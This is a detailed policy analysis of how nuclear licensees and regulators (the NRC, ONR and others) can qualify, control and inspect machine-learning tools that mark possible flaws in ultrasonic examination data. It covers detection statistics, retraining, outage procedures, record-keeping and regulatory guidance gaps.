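A test with 29 flaws supports a detection rate of 90 per cent only if the tool finds every flaw. If it misses one, the test needs 46 flaws to support the same rate.

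A test with ten flaws, Sweden's usual minimum, therefore proves little by itself, and the technical justification has to supply the rest of the evidence. That is reasonable when the justification rests on well-understood physics, but less so for a machine-learning model, particularly one that serves as a filter and must miss almost nothing. Software can read hundreds of flaws, so its test can be larger than an examiner's, but the number of different, realistic flaws that manufacturers have made still limits the test's size.

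The calculation also assumes that the test flaws are like the ones at the plant. Suppose a test has 24 deep flaws and 5 shallow ones, and the tool finds them all. This result supports a detection rate of 90 per cent for that mixture. But finding five out of five shallow flaws supports a rate of only 55 per cent for shallow flaws, which are the ones a licensee most needs to know about. Scanning one crack 29 times would not count as testing 29 flaws, and neither would using 29 virtual flaws copied from one original.

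Trueflaw's model for dissimilar metal welds may show how little a model's results on one set of flaws can tell us about its results on another. In 2022, Virkkunen marked the model's results on qualification data as "OK". Three years later, a version of the model missed three flaws in PNNL's mockups. The comparison is loose, because the model had probably changed and the slides don't explain what "OK" meant. Still, a licensee that had relied on the 2022 results would not have expected the missed flaws.

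### What the examiners' test leaves out

A combined test shows that examiners can interpret the software's marks, but not whether they would catch flaws the software missed. At Ringhals, and in EPRI's outline, examiners take their test only after the software has marked every flaw, so the test can't measure how often they would find an unmarked one.

This matters a great deal for a marker, whose safety case depends entirely on the examiner still reading everything, but not for a filter, whose procedure doesn't ask the examiner to look elsewhere. The qualification body could fix this by removing a few correct marks before giving candidates the data. A candidate who then missed those flaws would show, before the outage, that they had stopped reading the unmarked areas. As with seeded flaws in training, the results would be useful only when pooled across many candidates.

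An examiner in the Swedish blind test also knows that perhaps a third of the metal is flawed and that somebody is marking the answers. Neither is true at a plant. ENIQ acknowledges that differences between trials and real examinations may affect how well people appear to perform. It expects software to perform the same in both, which is reasonable if the data are alike. The certificate is therefore better evidence of how the software will perform than of how attentive the examiner will be late in a night shift.

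### When a changed model needs a new test

It is still unsettled how much of the qualification a retrained model should have to repeat.

The case for a full repeat is that training changes the numbers throughout a model, so a correction for one kind of signal can alter how it treats another. PNNL's two versions of Box behaved differently, which only testing revealed. A supplier that keeps submitting new versions will also sometimes pass by luck. A version that finds 90 per cent of flaws has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing a 29-flaw test. If a supplier submits five such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 21 per cent. Real versions would resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower.

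Retraining a model on a plant's own data can cause it to miss real flaws that resemble harmless conditions. After EPRI's on-site retraining in 2022, for example, the model might have missed a crack at the end of a tube if the crack looked like the harmless condition it had learned to ignore. The team's check against benchmark data would have revealed this only if the benchmark contained cracks near the ends of tubes.

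But site-specific training has clear benefits. In EPRI's trial, it more than halved the amount of marked data, with no reported loss of detection. If every retraining required a complete new qualification, plants would probably leave the unnecessary marks in place. Examiners would then get used to dismissing them, which might be more dangerous than the retraining. Full tests also use up blind test pieces, because the supplier learns a little more from each result about what the pieces contain.

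The existing rules on changing a qualified tool are mostly cautious but leave some room for judgement. EPRI wrote in 2022 that any change to the frozen model would invalidate its qualification. ENIQ holds improvements for the next qualified revision, and does not cover tools that keep learning after qualification. In Sweden, the contractor must tell SQC and the licensee about changes to the procedure or equipment, and SQC decides whether they need a supplementary qualification. The Swedish approach is the most practical of the three, as long as SQC, not the supplier, decides which changes are significant.

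A sensible rule would match the test to what changed. Testing the software can be quick, because the qualification body can keep a set of recorded blind scans and run each new version on them. It should compare the results flaw by flaw, since a new version can get the same total score while doing better on some flaws and worse on others. It should also add new flaws to the set from time to time and tell the supplier as little as possible about individual results.

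| Change | Reasonable minimum test |
|---|---|
| New report layout, same model | Confirm that the marks are identical, and retest examiners if the layout could change how they read them |
| New threshold | Run all the blind scans again and count both misses and false calls |
| Retraining to ignore a harmless signal | Run all the blind scans again, with added flaws that lie close to that signal or resemble it |
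| Retraining that greatly changes the number of marks | The same software test, plus a test of some examiners with the new output |
| New material, component, probe or flaw type | A full qualification for the new conditions |
| New role for the examiner | A new test of the examiners, and of the software if the role demands more of it |

Evidence from outside the industry could help determine how strict the third row should be. Elen says PNNL's next steps include retraining the weld models to assess whether plants need site-specific requirements. The most useful result would be a count of the flaws that a model found before retraining and missed afterwards. If that count stays at zero across many plants and kinds of flaw, the case for shorter tests will be much stronger.

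## Controlling the tool's use during an outage

A qualification certificate is valid only while the work stays within the tool's conditions of use, so the licensee needs a procedure for meeting those conditions under the time pressure of an outage. In the United States, that procedure has to meet the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*, a set of 18 quality assurance criteria dating from 1970. Criterion IX explicitly covers nondestructive testing and requires qualified people to do it using qualified procedures. Under Criterion I, a licensee can delegate quality assurance work to a contractor but remains responsible for it.

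Appendix B does not mention AI. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) discuss it in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither a requirement nor guidance. The paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. AI-assisted analysis of a reactor head probably belongs with the systems whose failure could affect safety but whose output people can check before acting on it. For these, the paper calls for robust verification, because "an unrevealed error could significantly impact safety". An unmarked crack would be such an error. The paper also notes that no method yet exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail, so much of the protection may have to come from the controls around it.

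At an imaginary pressurised water reactor with 80 head penetrations, the first examiner reads all the data without the tool, and the second reads only the areas the tool marks. The example uses PNNL's time of 90 minutes for a full reading and the 4 minutes that EPRI's analysts averaged on marked areas.

### Before the outage

The licensee starts with a one-page statement of the tool's conditions of use and compares each line with the plant's drawings and the contractor's plan.

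| Condition | Qualified for | Planned for this head | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Straight penetration tubes | 78 straight tubes, 2 tapered | Two examiners read the tapered tubes in full, without the tool |
| Material | Alloy 600 | Alloy 600 | Accept |
| Flaws | Cracks at least 3 mm deep, along or around the tube | Detection target of 3 mm | Accept |
| Probe and method | Time-of-flight diffraction, probe type P1 | Same | Accept |
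| Data file | Acquisition software 7.2 | Acquisition software 7.3 | Contractor goes back to 7.2 |
| Model and threshold | Version 3.1, threshold 0.40 | Same | Accept |
| Human role | First examiner reads everything, second reads marked areas | Same | Accept |
| What the output does not establish | Flaw size, or the condition of metal the probe did not reach | Separate sizing procedure and coverage record | Accept |

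This comparison catches what CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call off-label use. One of their examples is using a weld inspection model on a different type of weld. The comparison might take an engineer a day. A licensee that skipped it may still have the form on file, but the third column will be a word-for-word copy of the second, with no drawing numbers.

The licensee should then run the frozen tool on data from the last outage. EPRI suggests this for planning, since the share of data the tool marks shows how much reading to expect. The run also produces a baseline for each penetration for later use, and the records will contain no baseline if nobody did it. A data coordinator should do the run, so that the examiners don't learn in advance where the tool makes its marks. It takes less than a minute per file.

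The change may need the NRC's approval, although 10 CFR 50.59 lets a plant make many changes on its own authority. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change partly by whether it affects a design function, and the NRC's notice in the Federal Register (1999) discusses changes to procedures "as described in the safety analysis report", the plant's main safety document. A plant needs prior approval if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident.

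A new way of reading ultrasonic data will often fall outside this test, because Section 50.59 does not apply where another regulation sets more specific criteria for a change, and 50.55a already governs these examinations. But if the licensee committed in its safety analysis report to having two people read all the data, it can't drop the second full reading without an evaluation. Screening the change should take an engineer a few hours. If a licensee forgot to screen it, the procedure revision that introduced the tool will have no screening form attached.

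Supplier oversight takes longer. Under Criterion VII of Appendix B, the plant must have evidence on site that purchased equipment meets the contract before anyone uses it, and the licensee must periodically assess how well its suppliers control quality. The contract should therefore require the supplier to:

- list the data it used for training and testing
- announce every change to the model
- report promptly any flaw the model has missed at another plant.

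The list of data matters because overlap between datasets can inflate a model's test results, as Al Rashdan and colleagues warn. Promotional or research papers cannot replace this evidence. EPRI's 2022 brief, for instance, carries a notice that its technical contents were not prepared under the EPRI quality programme that meets Appendix B. A licensee can use the brief to decide whether the tool is worth evaluating, but not to accept the tool for a credited examination.

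The contract should also specify who must report defects. eCFR's *Part 50* counts safety-related inspection and testing services as part of a "basic component", in a definition written for plants under construction. 10 CFR Part 21, the defect-reporting rule that covers operating plants, uses similar wording. It is less clear whether Part 21 covers a model supplied separately from the examination service, so the purchase order should state whether it applies. A full supplier audit could take several person-weeks, though utilities can share the cost. Signs of neglect include a certificate dated after the tool's first use, or a purchase order that gives only a product name and a price.

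The last step is to train and authorise the examiners. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that training may need to cover how to recognise an AI failure, how to step in and how to bring the system back into use. The evidence is strongest for practice on cases where the tool fails. Criterion II requires proficiency to be achieved and maintained, and many months may pass between outages, so authorisation should lapse after a set time and whenever the model changes. A refresher might take a day per examiner. This step catches examiners who know ultrasonics well but don't know what the current version tends to miss. If the licensee neglected it, the records will contain the initials of examiners whose authorisation had expired or was for an older version.

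### During the analysis

The controls in the table follow the order of the work. The costs assume four days of analysis in two shifts a day.

| Control | Failure it catches | Cost for this head | Sign of neglect in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data before the tool runs | Lost contact, wrong settings, gaps in coverage | Seconds per file, plus any rescans | Processed files with missing stretches, or no rejected file all outage |
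| Lock the model and threshold | On-site retraining, a changed threshold, damaged software | 16 runs of a reference file | Different version numbers, or a shift with no reference run |
| Complete the first reading before releasing the tool's output | An examiner who copies the marks or skips unmarked areas | 120 hours | A signature later than the release, or readings that lasted minutes |
| Have the second examiner read 16 penetrations in full, before seeing any marks | Flaws that both the first examiner and the tool missed | 24 hours | A sample that someone chose after seeing the output |
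| Settle disagreements by rule | A crack that someone dismissed because the tool was silent | Perhaps 15 minutes each | An indication that disappears from the first examiner's record |
| Return to full manual analysis | Continued use of a failing tool | Up to 93 hours | A logged trigger, after which the tool's results still count |

The first of these controls can use an idea from the three regulators' paper, which is to limit an AI system's inputs and outputs with conventional software. A small conventional program can compare the probe, settings and software version in each file with the one-page statement and reject any file that doesn't match. It can also check that the lateral wave, the probe's direct signal, is present along the whole scan. A gap usually means that the probe lost contact, but an inner-surface crack can also cause one, so the program must send the file to an examiner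 rather than discard it. If the gap remains after a rescan, the examiner should treat it as a possible flaw.

The same program could remove the boxes' dimensions from the tool's output, so that nobody uses them as crack sizes. It could also add the coverage achieved to every report, including those with no detections.

To lock the model, the licensee records a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software files that changes if anyone alters them. Only the licensee's own lead for nondestructive examination should be able to install a new version. At the start and end of each shift, the coordinator runs a reference file with known flaws and checks that the tool's marks are identical to those on record. This is similar to calibrating a probe. If the check at the end of a shift fails, the tool's results since the last good check no longer count. At about 10 penetrations per shift,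 this would add about 15 hours of reading.

The lock also has to prevent well-meant changes, such as retraining. EPRI's on-site retraining in 2022 improved the model. A licensee can try the same thing, but on a separate computer and outside the credited examination.

A reference file shows that the software has not changed, but not that today's scans suit it, so the coordinator should also compare the share of data marked in each penetration with its baseline. A reasonable first rule would be to investigate any share below a quarter of the baseline or above three times it. EPRI's tool correctly marked previously repaired places in its trial, so if a head has such places, the tool should mark them again at every outage. Checking this costs nothing and tests the probe, the file and the model together on the plant's own metal. But repairs may be easier to detect than cracks, so this check can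 reveal only gross failures.

The first reading is by far the most expensive control, and the outage schedule will create pressure to rush or skip it. The coordinator can protect it by withholding the tool's output for each penetration until the first examiner has signed the record. If the tool and the first examiner both miss a crack in one of the 78 straight tubes, the sample of 16 full second readings has only about a one in five chance of including that tube.

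When the tool and an examiner disagree, the rule should favour whichever reported something. If the first examiner reports an indication that the tool left unmarked, the indication stands until a senior examiner has explained it from the raw data. The missing mark is not a reason to dismiss it. If the tool marks a place that the first examiner passed over, the second examiner writes down what caused the signal and refers any doubt to the senior examiner. "No change since the last outage" should not be enough to close a case. Reviewers at Comanche Peak dismissed a signal from a flaw largely on that ground.

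The procedure has to list the events that require the plant to stop using the tool. These should include a confirmed flaw that the tool should have marked but did not, a failed reference check, an unapproved version, and a marked share that nobody can explain. Criterion I requires quality assurance staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule, so the outage manager should not be the one who decides to stop.

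The licensee also needs enough examiners to carry on without the tool. If the tool fails after the last penetration, the second examiner will have read only the marked areas of 62 tubes, and reading them in full would take 93 hours. Four examiners could do it in about two days, if the licensee has kept them available. A licensee that sends its spare examiners home because the tool is so fast no longer has a fallback, even if its procedure describes one. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also raise the easily forgotten question of when and how control can go back to the AI. A sensible answer is that the tool stays off until someone has found the cause, the tool marks the reference file correctly again and the licensee's lead has signed for the restart.

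### After the analysis

Criterion XVII requires examination records to identify who did the work, what they observed, whether the result was acceptable and what they did about any deficiency. For an AI tool, the licensee also needs the raw scans, the tool's complete output, the version and threshold, and the reason for each decision. It should keep a working copy of the frozen model too. At Comanche Peak, NRC staff learned a great deal from watching the old program reprocess old data, which required both to still exist. The contract may have to give the licensee the right to keep the model. EPRI notes that users can erase the data and output from the ML box after an examination. The procedure should therefore state who copies the results and when, because nobody can reproduce the reports without them.

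The completed record for the imaginary head might look like this:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Penetrations | 80, of which 78 with the tool |
| Files the data check held | 5, all for lost contact; contractor rescanned them |
| Reference file | 16 runs, all with the expected marks |
| Share of data marked | 2.1%, against 2.0% at the last outage |
| Penetration outside its baseline | No. 47, with 0.3% marked against 1.9% last time. The contractor had set the gain too low. Rescan, then full readings by both examiners |
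| Marks | 240: 134 from weld boundaries or mechanical effects, 70 from other harmless conditions, 31 with no visible cause, 4 old repairs, 1 possible crack |
| First examiner's indications | 6: the 4 repairs, the possible crack, and 1 that the tool did not mark |
| Disagreements | 3. The unmarked indication was a scratch, and two suspicious marks were weld boundaries |
| Reading time | About 155 hours, against 240 for two full readings |
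| Corrective action entries | 2: the low gain, and the contractor's plan to use unapproved acquisition software |

Penetration 47 is the most instructive entry. The low gain made the tool mark fewer places, as it did in Oak Ridge's experiments, and an examiner who saw only a short list of marks would have had no reason to worry. The data check missed the problem because it was not set up to check gain, which the licensee can now add.

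EPRI's average of 4 minutes per penetration included giving a reason for every mark. EPRI considers this level of detail unnecessary in a routine analysis, but a licensee should still record these reasons during the first few outages. Without them, the licensee can't tell the tool's real errors from marks that were worth checking.

The reasons also make it possible to track trends between outages. If about 30 marks per outage typically have no visible cause, chance alone would rarely take the count below 19 or above 41, so a count of 50 would need an explanation. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend this kind of monitoring because the data an AI system receives can drift away from its training data. Freezing the model does not prevent this drift, because probes wear out, contractors change and the head ages.

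A single plant will see too few misses to identify a trend. In the example, the tool marked all five real features, but five is too small a sample to show much about how often it misses, and the next inspection will cover the same four repairs. Licensees would have to pool their results, and the supplier or EPRI is the obvious party to collect them. Comparing the tool's marks with the examiners' calls might take an engineer two or three days per outage. If a licensee has neglected this, the file will contain the marks and the calls but nothing that links them.

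Errors then go into the corrective action programme, the system a plant uses to track problems until someone has fixed them. Criterion XVI requires the licensee to identify and correct such conditions promptly. For significant ones, the licensee must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and report to management. An entry for each of the 31 unexplained marks would overload the programme, so the entries should cover confirmed misses, unapproved versions, skipped readings and trends outside their limits. If the analysis log is full of such events but the corrective action file is empty, that is probably the clearest sign of neglect in the whole procedure. A first outage with a new tool and no problems at all also deserves some suspicion.

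10 CFR 50.9 requires the information a licensee submits to the NRC, and the records that NRC rules oblige it to keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. "Two qualified examiners reviewed all the data" is standard language after a conventional examination, and someone could easily copy it from the last report. In the example, it would be false for 61 of the 80 penetrations, and anyone who checked the reading times in the log would be able to see that. An accurate version would state that one examiner read all the data, and that the second read all the data from 19 penetrations but only the areas marked by version 3.1 of the software in the other 61.

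Some of these duties may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal for a voluntary Appendix T, which eligible applicants could use instead of Appendix B. Appendix T would let the NRC remove supplier oversight where appropriate. The same proposal would let licensees use risk calculations in 50.59 reviews. The NRC's chairman was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports a September proposal to reduce routine recordkeeping at existing plants. Before each outage, a licensee should check which rules are in force. It would be unwise to stop keeping the scans, marks and decisions, even if the rules allowed it, because without them the licensee could not find out years later whether the tool had missed a crack or an examiner had dismissed it.

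## Preparing the regulator's rules, guidance and staff

The regulator can use a licensee's records only if its inspectors can interpret them. Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices check many kinds of work, most of which involve no machine learning, and some may first encounter an AI-assisted examination during an outage.

### How an inspector can misjudge a tool

An inspector may mistake a qualification certificate for general approval of the product. For example, a contractor may have valid certificates for a head-penetration model and all its examiners, but may also have used the model on tapered tubes, which its certificate does not cover. An inspector who checks only the certificates would miss this. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the UK regulator's account of a joint trial with industry, concludes that a tool needs re-validation for each new application, even if its function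 is similar.

The phrase "human in the loop" can also mislead. Slider and Voelsing told the NRC that the industry keeps a human in the loop to validate AI output and make decisions. That description fits both an examiner who spends 90 minutes reading all the data from a penetration and one who spends 4 minutes on the marked areas. Either may be proper, depending on the procedure, so an inspector can't tell from the phrase whether the examiner did the required reading. Stein likewise points out that, in regulators' own work, a signature at the end of an AI workflow does not prove that anyone reviewed the substance of the analysis.

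An inspector can also distrust a sound tool. An inspector who learns that only one of a tool's 240 marks on a vessel head was a possible crack might decide that the tool doesn't work and press the licensee to drop it. If the tool was an independent second reader, dropping it could be a serious mistake, because the plant would lose a chance to catch flaws that the examiner missed.

According to ONR, regulators as well as companies need to combine knowledge of AI with a deep understanding of the particular use. Few regional inspectors will have both, so they need written guidance.

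### What the 2024 gap analysis found

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its rules could cope with AI. Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, did the analysis, and the NRC published it in October 2024. It covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet them. Nuclear Engineering International lists the three questions the analysts asked:

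- Can a plant use AI for the work this guide covers?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
- Does the guide help someone evaluate that use?

They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The last column of the table applies each category to ultrasonic examination.

| Category | The gap | Bearing on ultrasonic examination |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does the task | Strong: who has to read the scan? |
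| Special computations | Too little guidance on judging calculations made with AI | Some: a model's scores are such calculations |
| Testing before a plant operates | Test programmes may leave out AI systems | Little |
| Habitability | Guides assume that people occupy the control room | None |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do the recurring checks | Strong: in-service examination is a recurring check |
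| Software for safety-related uses | Guides are adequate but may need supplements | Some: control of versions and data |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals | Little |
| Training and human factors | Unclear how training should change when AI takes over part of a job | Strong: examiners must learn how the tool fails |

Periodic testing is the largest category, and the NRC's lists put training and human factors under "miscellaneous". These subjects matter more than that label suggests, because examiners can get into the habit of reviewing only the data a tool marks. The tool then works as a filter, even though its software hasn't changed.

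Few of the regulations conflict with the use of AI. Most require an action without specifying that a person must do it, and they usually don't prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions include models of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, which must be based on physics. The NRC therefore considers its framework "generally sufficient", though it thinks some areas may need clarification.

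That is a fair answer to whether plants may use AI, but it is less helpful to someone judging a particular use. If a rule only requires an examination, an inspector can't use it to decide whether 4 minutes of reading was enough. For ultrasonic work, the inspector has to find the answer in the ASME Code, the qualified procedure and the licensee's commitments. A general guide on AI could supplement these but not replace them.

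The analysts suggested writing a few new guides on shared problems instead of adding AI to existing guides one at a time. For one of these problems, fail-safe design, they wanted AI systems to detect input that differs greatly from the training data and to stop errors from spreading. A guide that required this would address one of the worst failures in Oak Ridge's experiments, where networks marked nothing when given unfamiliar scans.

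### What form the guidance should take

An NRC working group then considered how to act on the analysis. It discussed nine options and divided them into two sets. Dennis (2025) presented the group's findings in September 2025, in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| 1. A NUREG, the NRC's series of formal technical reports | 6. Revise existing regulatory guides one by one |
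| 2. A research information letter, which passes research results to other NRC staff | 7. Rely on consensus AI standards |
| 3. Interim staff guidance | 8. Change nothing |
| 4. A staff desk guide | 9. Write new regulations |
| 5. One universal regulatory guide for AI | |

The first five options are probably not numbered in order of preference, because the group thought each could suit a different purpose. It advised each part of the NRC to make its own choice. For example, it said a desk guide might suit inspectors but would not help with a cyber security plan. In February 2025, by contrast, the NRC was still considering whether it needed a single guide for both oversight staff and licence applicants, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

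The NRC could write a desk guide largely with its own staff, whereas the more complex options could need outside help. A few pages would be enough to explain what a certificate covers, how a marker differs from a filter, and whom to call at headquarters. But a desk guide only advises staff and doesn't bind licensees, so an inspector who found a licensee departing from it would still need to show that the licensee had broken a regulation, a licence condition or its own procedure.

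Dennis also observed that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete. Similarly, if a licensee has kept no reference-file results, an inspector without guidance can't easily tell whether the licensee neglected a normal control or never needed it.

### What the NRC had produced by late 2026

The most developed work is a tabletop exercise, a trial review of an invented application. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise, in which Argonne National Laboratory played the applicant and Sandia National Laboratories the reviewer. Argonne's system monitored equipment that purifies liquid sodium. It compared sensor readings with a physics-based model and ranked the likely faults.

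Sandia first used a checklist to decide whether the application was ready for review. The checklist rates an AI system from 1 to 4 on performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. A 3 for performance requires a test on the specific task, and a 4 requires a test with the end user and a strong account of the uncertainty. PNNL's test of Box would probably earn a 3, because no examiner used the marks to make decisions. The reviewers considered "too much trust in AI" under usability, so over-reliance counts as part of the system's safety under the checklist.

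Many of Sandia's follow-up questions would also apply to a flaw-finding tool. The reviewers asked how the applicant had divided its data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, how the applicant set the detection threshold, and how it would decide when to recalibrate the system. They concluded that applicants are more thorough when they know the criteria in advance, which is a good reason to publish a desk guide even if its main readers are inspectors.

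Vilim and colleagues expected to publish the full report in early 2026, but NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists only a March presentation of a draft. In May, the NRC met with industry to discuss digital monitoring of equipment, partly to support future guidance "as needed" (NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring*, 2026). Neither effort deals with ultrasonic examination.

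The NRC does not appear to have published a desk guide on AI for its inspectors. It may have one for internal use, but its page on preparing for AI in the industry, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, still refers only to "potential updates to guidance and inspection practices". An inspector who visits an AI-assisted examination this winter will therefore probably have to rely on general inspection procedures and advice from headquarters.

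### Four ways to gain assurance

Inspection is only one way for a regulator to satisfy itself that a tool is safe to use.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Reviewers can find weak evidence before anyone relies on the tool | They can't see how examiners will behave later | NRC review of a request to depart from the ASME Code |
| An outside qualification body | The tool and the examiners face a blind test | The result covers only the combination tested | The Swedish process |
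| Inspection afterwards | Inspectors can check actual use | They see only a sample, perhaps after the plant has restarted | Visits by NRC regional inspectors |
| Joint trials | Regulators and companies find problems early | A successful trial does not approve anything | The UK sandbox and RegLab |

The methods detect different failures, so a regulator that used only one would miss some. Approval and qualification can't show that an examiner later stopped reading areas the tool hadn't marked. Inspectors could find that in the logs, but they can't measure the tool's detection rate by visiting a plant, because nobody knows where the plant's flaws are.

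If an American contractor qualifies an AI-assisted procedure under the existing Code, a regional inspector could be the first NRC employee to examine its credited use. That possibility makes early joint work more valuable.

In **the UK sandbox**, which ONR ran for seven months until March 2026, regulators and four nuclear companies discussed realistic uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. The examples were more detailed than those in a 2023 pilot, and one concerned radiographs, which are X-ray-type images of welds.

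Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C proposed to let one AI component sort radiographs by whether they show defects, and another decide which defects are acceptable. A radiographer would review all the radiographs with unacceptable defects, but only a periodic sample of those the AI cleared. The AI would therefore be a filter for most radiographs, and close to the sole analyst for those it clears.

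The target, which ONR describes as the current industry standard, is to detect 90 per cent of unacceptable defects with 95 per cent confidence. An AI that only just met this target would miss 100 of every 1,000 such defects. A radiographer who re-read one in twenty of the films it cleared would have a chance to find about five of those 100. Sampling on this scale could show that the AI was missing defects, but it would find very few of them.

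The training and test sets contain images of each defect type but no "normal" images, so testing gives little idea of how often the AI would report defects in sound welds, which make up most of a plant's welds. An inspector who saw only the detection target would not know to ask about this.

Participants worked through parts of a mock assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Its three main claims were that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start and that it will continue to meet them. The last claim is probably the most useful to an inspector, since it covers changes in the data, the software and the people after qualification. Participants thought that not every change should require complete re-validation, but that companies need a method for deciding which do.

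ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with UK regulation, but this finding was based on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position. The short timetable also restricted the involvement of suppliers, who often know most about a model's limits.

Joint trials can bring a regulator uncomfortably close to the companies it regulates. ONR has a partial safeguard, because an independent regulatory team would assess any real application. The trials depend on competitive government grants, so ONR wants new funding, and one option is for industry to pay for trials according to priorities agreed across the industry. Industry fees often fund regulators. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* lists $929 million in fee-based funds in the agency's $1,001 million budget for 2026. The greater risk is that the companies would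 choose what the trials study, and they have little reason to choose their own examiners' over-reliance on AI.

**RegLab**, run by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, applied a similar method internationally. Regulators, licensees and technologists spent two workshops on an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they recommended independent checks on the data and tight limits to keep an AI system within the conditions it was trained for. For uses with serious consequences, they thought an explanation of the AI's output was not enough and wanted other barriers too, such as a rule-based program or a physics model that checks the result.

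The trial did not cover ultrasonic tools, but those recommendations fit them well. A conventional program that checks each scan file's settings would be one such barrier.

At a September 2024 workshop, American companies asked the NRC for sandboxes of this kind (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). The tabletop exercise partly serves this purpose, but national laboratories took both main roles. In a version for inspectors, the organizers could add a few departures from the conditions of use to a real licensee's records and count how many the inspectors find.

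### Flexible rules or firmer guidance

Slider and Voelsing want a regulatory framework that is flexible and graded, with effort matched to what is at stake. They argue that AI includes many technologies and that a given application can use it in many ways. Heavy rules could discourage uses that improve safety. It would make little sense to hold a program that summarises meeting notes to the same standard as one that decides which parts of a weld an examiner sees.

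British law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to show how they will meet them. ONR also argues that this accommodates new technology better than detailed rules, which take years to mature. The slow adoption of new ASME Code editions supports the argument. For ultrasonic examination, though, the British and American approaches differ less than they appear to, because the American performance demonstration also judges a procedure mainly by its results.

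Flexible guidance leaves more work to whoever has to judge each case, which is the argument for making it firmer. ONR expects that, for now, each application will need its own framework for evidence. A licensee with a team of specialists can build one, and a headquarters reviewer with several months can assess it. But a regional inspector with a few days on site can't work out how to judge a tool from scratch, and two inspectors who tried might reach different conclusions about the same tool. RegLab's participants evidently saw a similar need, as they called for a group to write technical guidance on topics such as validation and standards for uncertainty.

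These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a graded approach works only if somebody writes down the grades. For flaw-finding tools, the grade could depend on whether the examination is credited and how much of the data a person still reads. A tool that checks a contractor's results after a normal examination would need little scrutiny. A tool that filters data in a credited examination would need evidence of its detection rate, a locked version and proof that examiners used it in its approved role. Guidance could be firm about these kinds of evidence and let the licensee choose the method.

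The working group asked industry whether it preferred guidance from the NRC or an industry-led approach. Industry knows the tools better than the NRC does, and EPRI could probably produce a draft sooner. But because EPRI has a stake in the leading tool, the NRC should at least write the part on when its own inspectors should be dissatisfied.

### Who will inspect, and with how many people

The NRC is changing its AI strategy, organisation and oversight rules at the same time. Together, these changes could affect how much time and expert help inspectors get, though we have found no evidence that any of them takes plant inspections away from the regional offices.

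The NRC's AI strategy has shifted towards the agency's own use of AI. The first goal of its 2023 plan was readiness for regulatory decisions. The three goals of the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) are staff productivity, staff training and the systems that support AI inside the NRC. Training in how to use a chatbot is unlikely to teach an inspector how a flaw-finding model fails. The NRC is now rewriting the plan, and *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in September that the new version was months away. A useful addition would be a named team that inspectors could call about licensees' AI tools.

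The NRC's reorganisation took effect on 15 June 2026 and groups work around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. The NRC's summary does not mention the regional offices, but headquarters offices have changed, so an inspector's usual contact for examination questions may now be in a different office. The NRC has also created a steering committee for AI and data, meant to coordinate preparations for AI in regulated activities (NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*).

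Changes to the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for inspecting and rating operating plants, could matter more. A 2025 executive order directed the agency to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC staff proposed revisions that June, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a later proposal to overhaul licensing and oversight regulations. If inspectors get fewer hours, they will review fewer samples of each kind of work, and an AI-assisted examination could more easily go unchecked.

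The NRC can quickly close issues of very low safety significance without settling exactly what the plant's licence requires. In May 2025 it extended this process to cases where it is unclear whether a licensee has met a requirement (NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*). The process saves effort on trivial matters, but without guidance on AI, many questions about a tool's use will have no clear answer, and most will look minor because the plant found no crack. Inspectors could close a series of such questions without anyone noticing that they share a cause. Headquarters could guard against this by listing every AI-related issue that inspectors close this way.

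The NRC also has fewer staff. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees, including subject matter experts, in 16 months and added 59 (Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026)).

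The decline may have slowed. The NRC's figures for its financial year, which began in October 2025, show the following:

| Period | Hired | Left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 17 | 289 |
| April to June 2026 | 55 | 68 |

However, the NRC took on about 50 summer students in the second period. If the 55 include them, permanent hiring barely improved.

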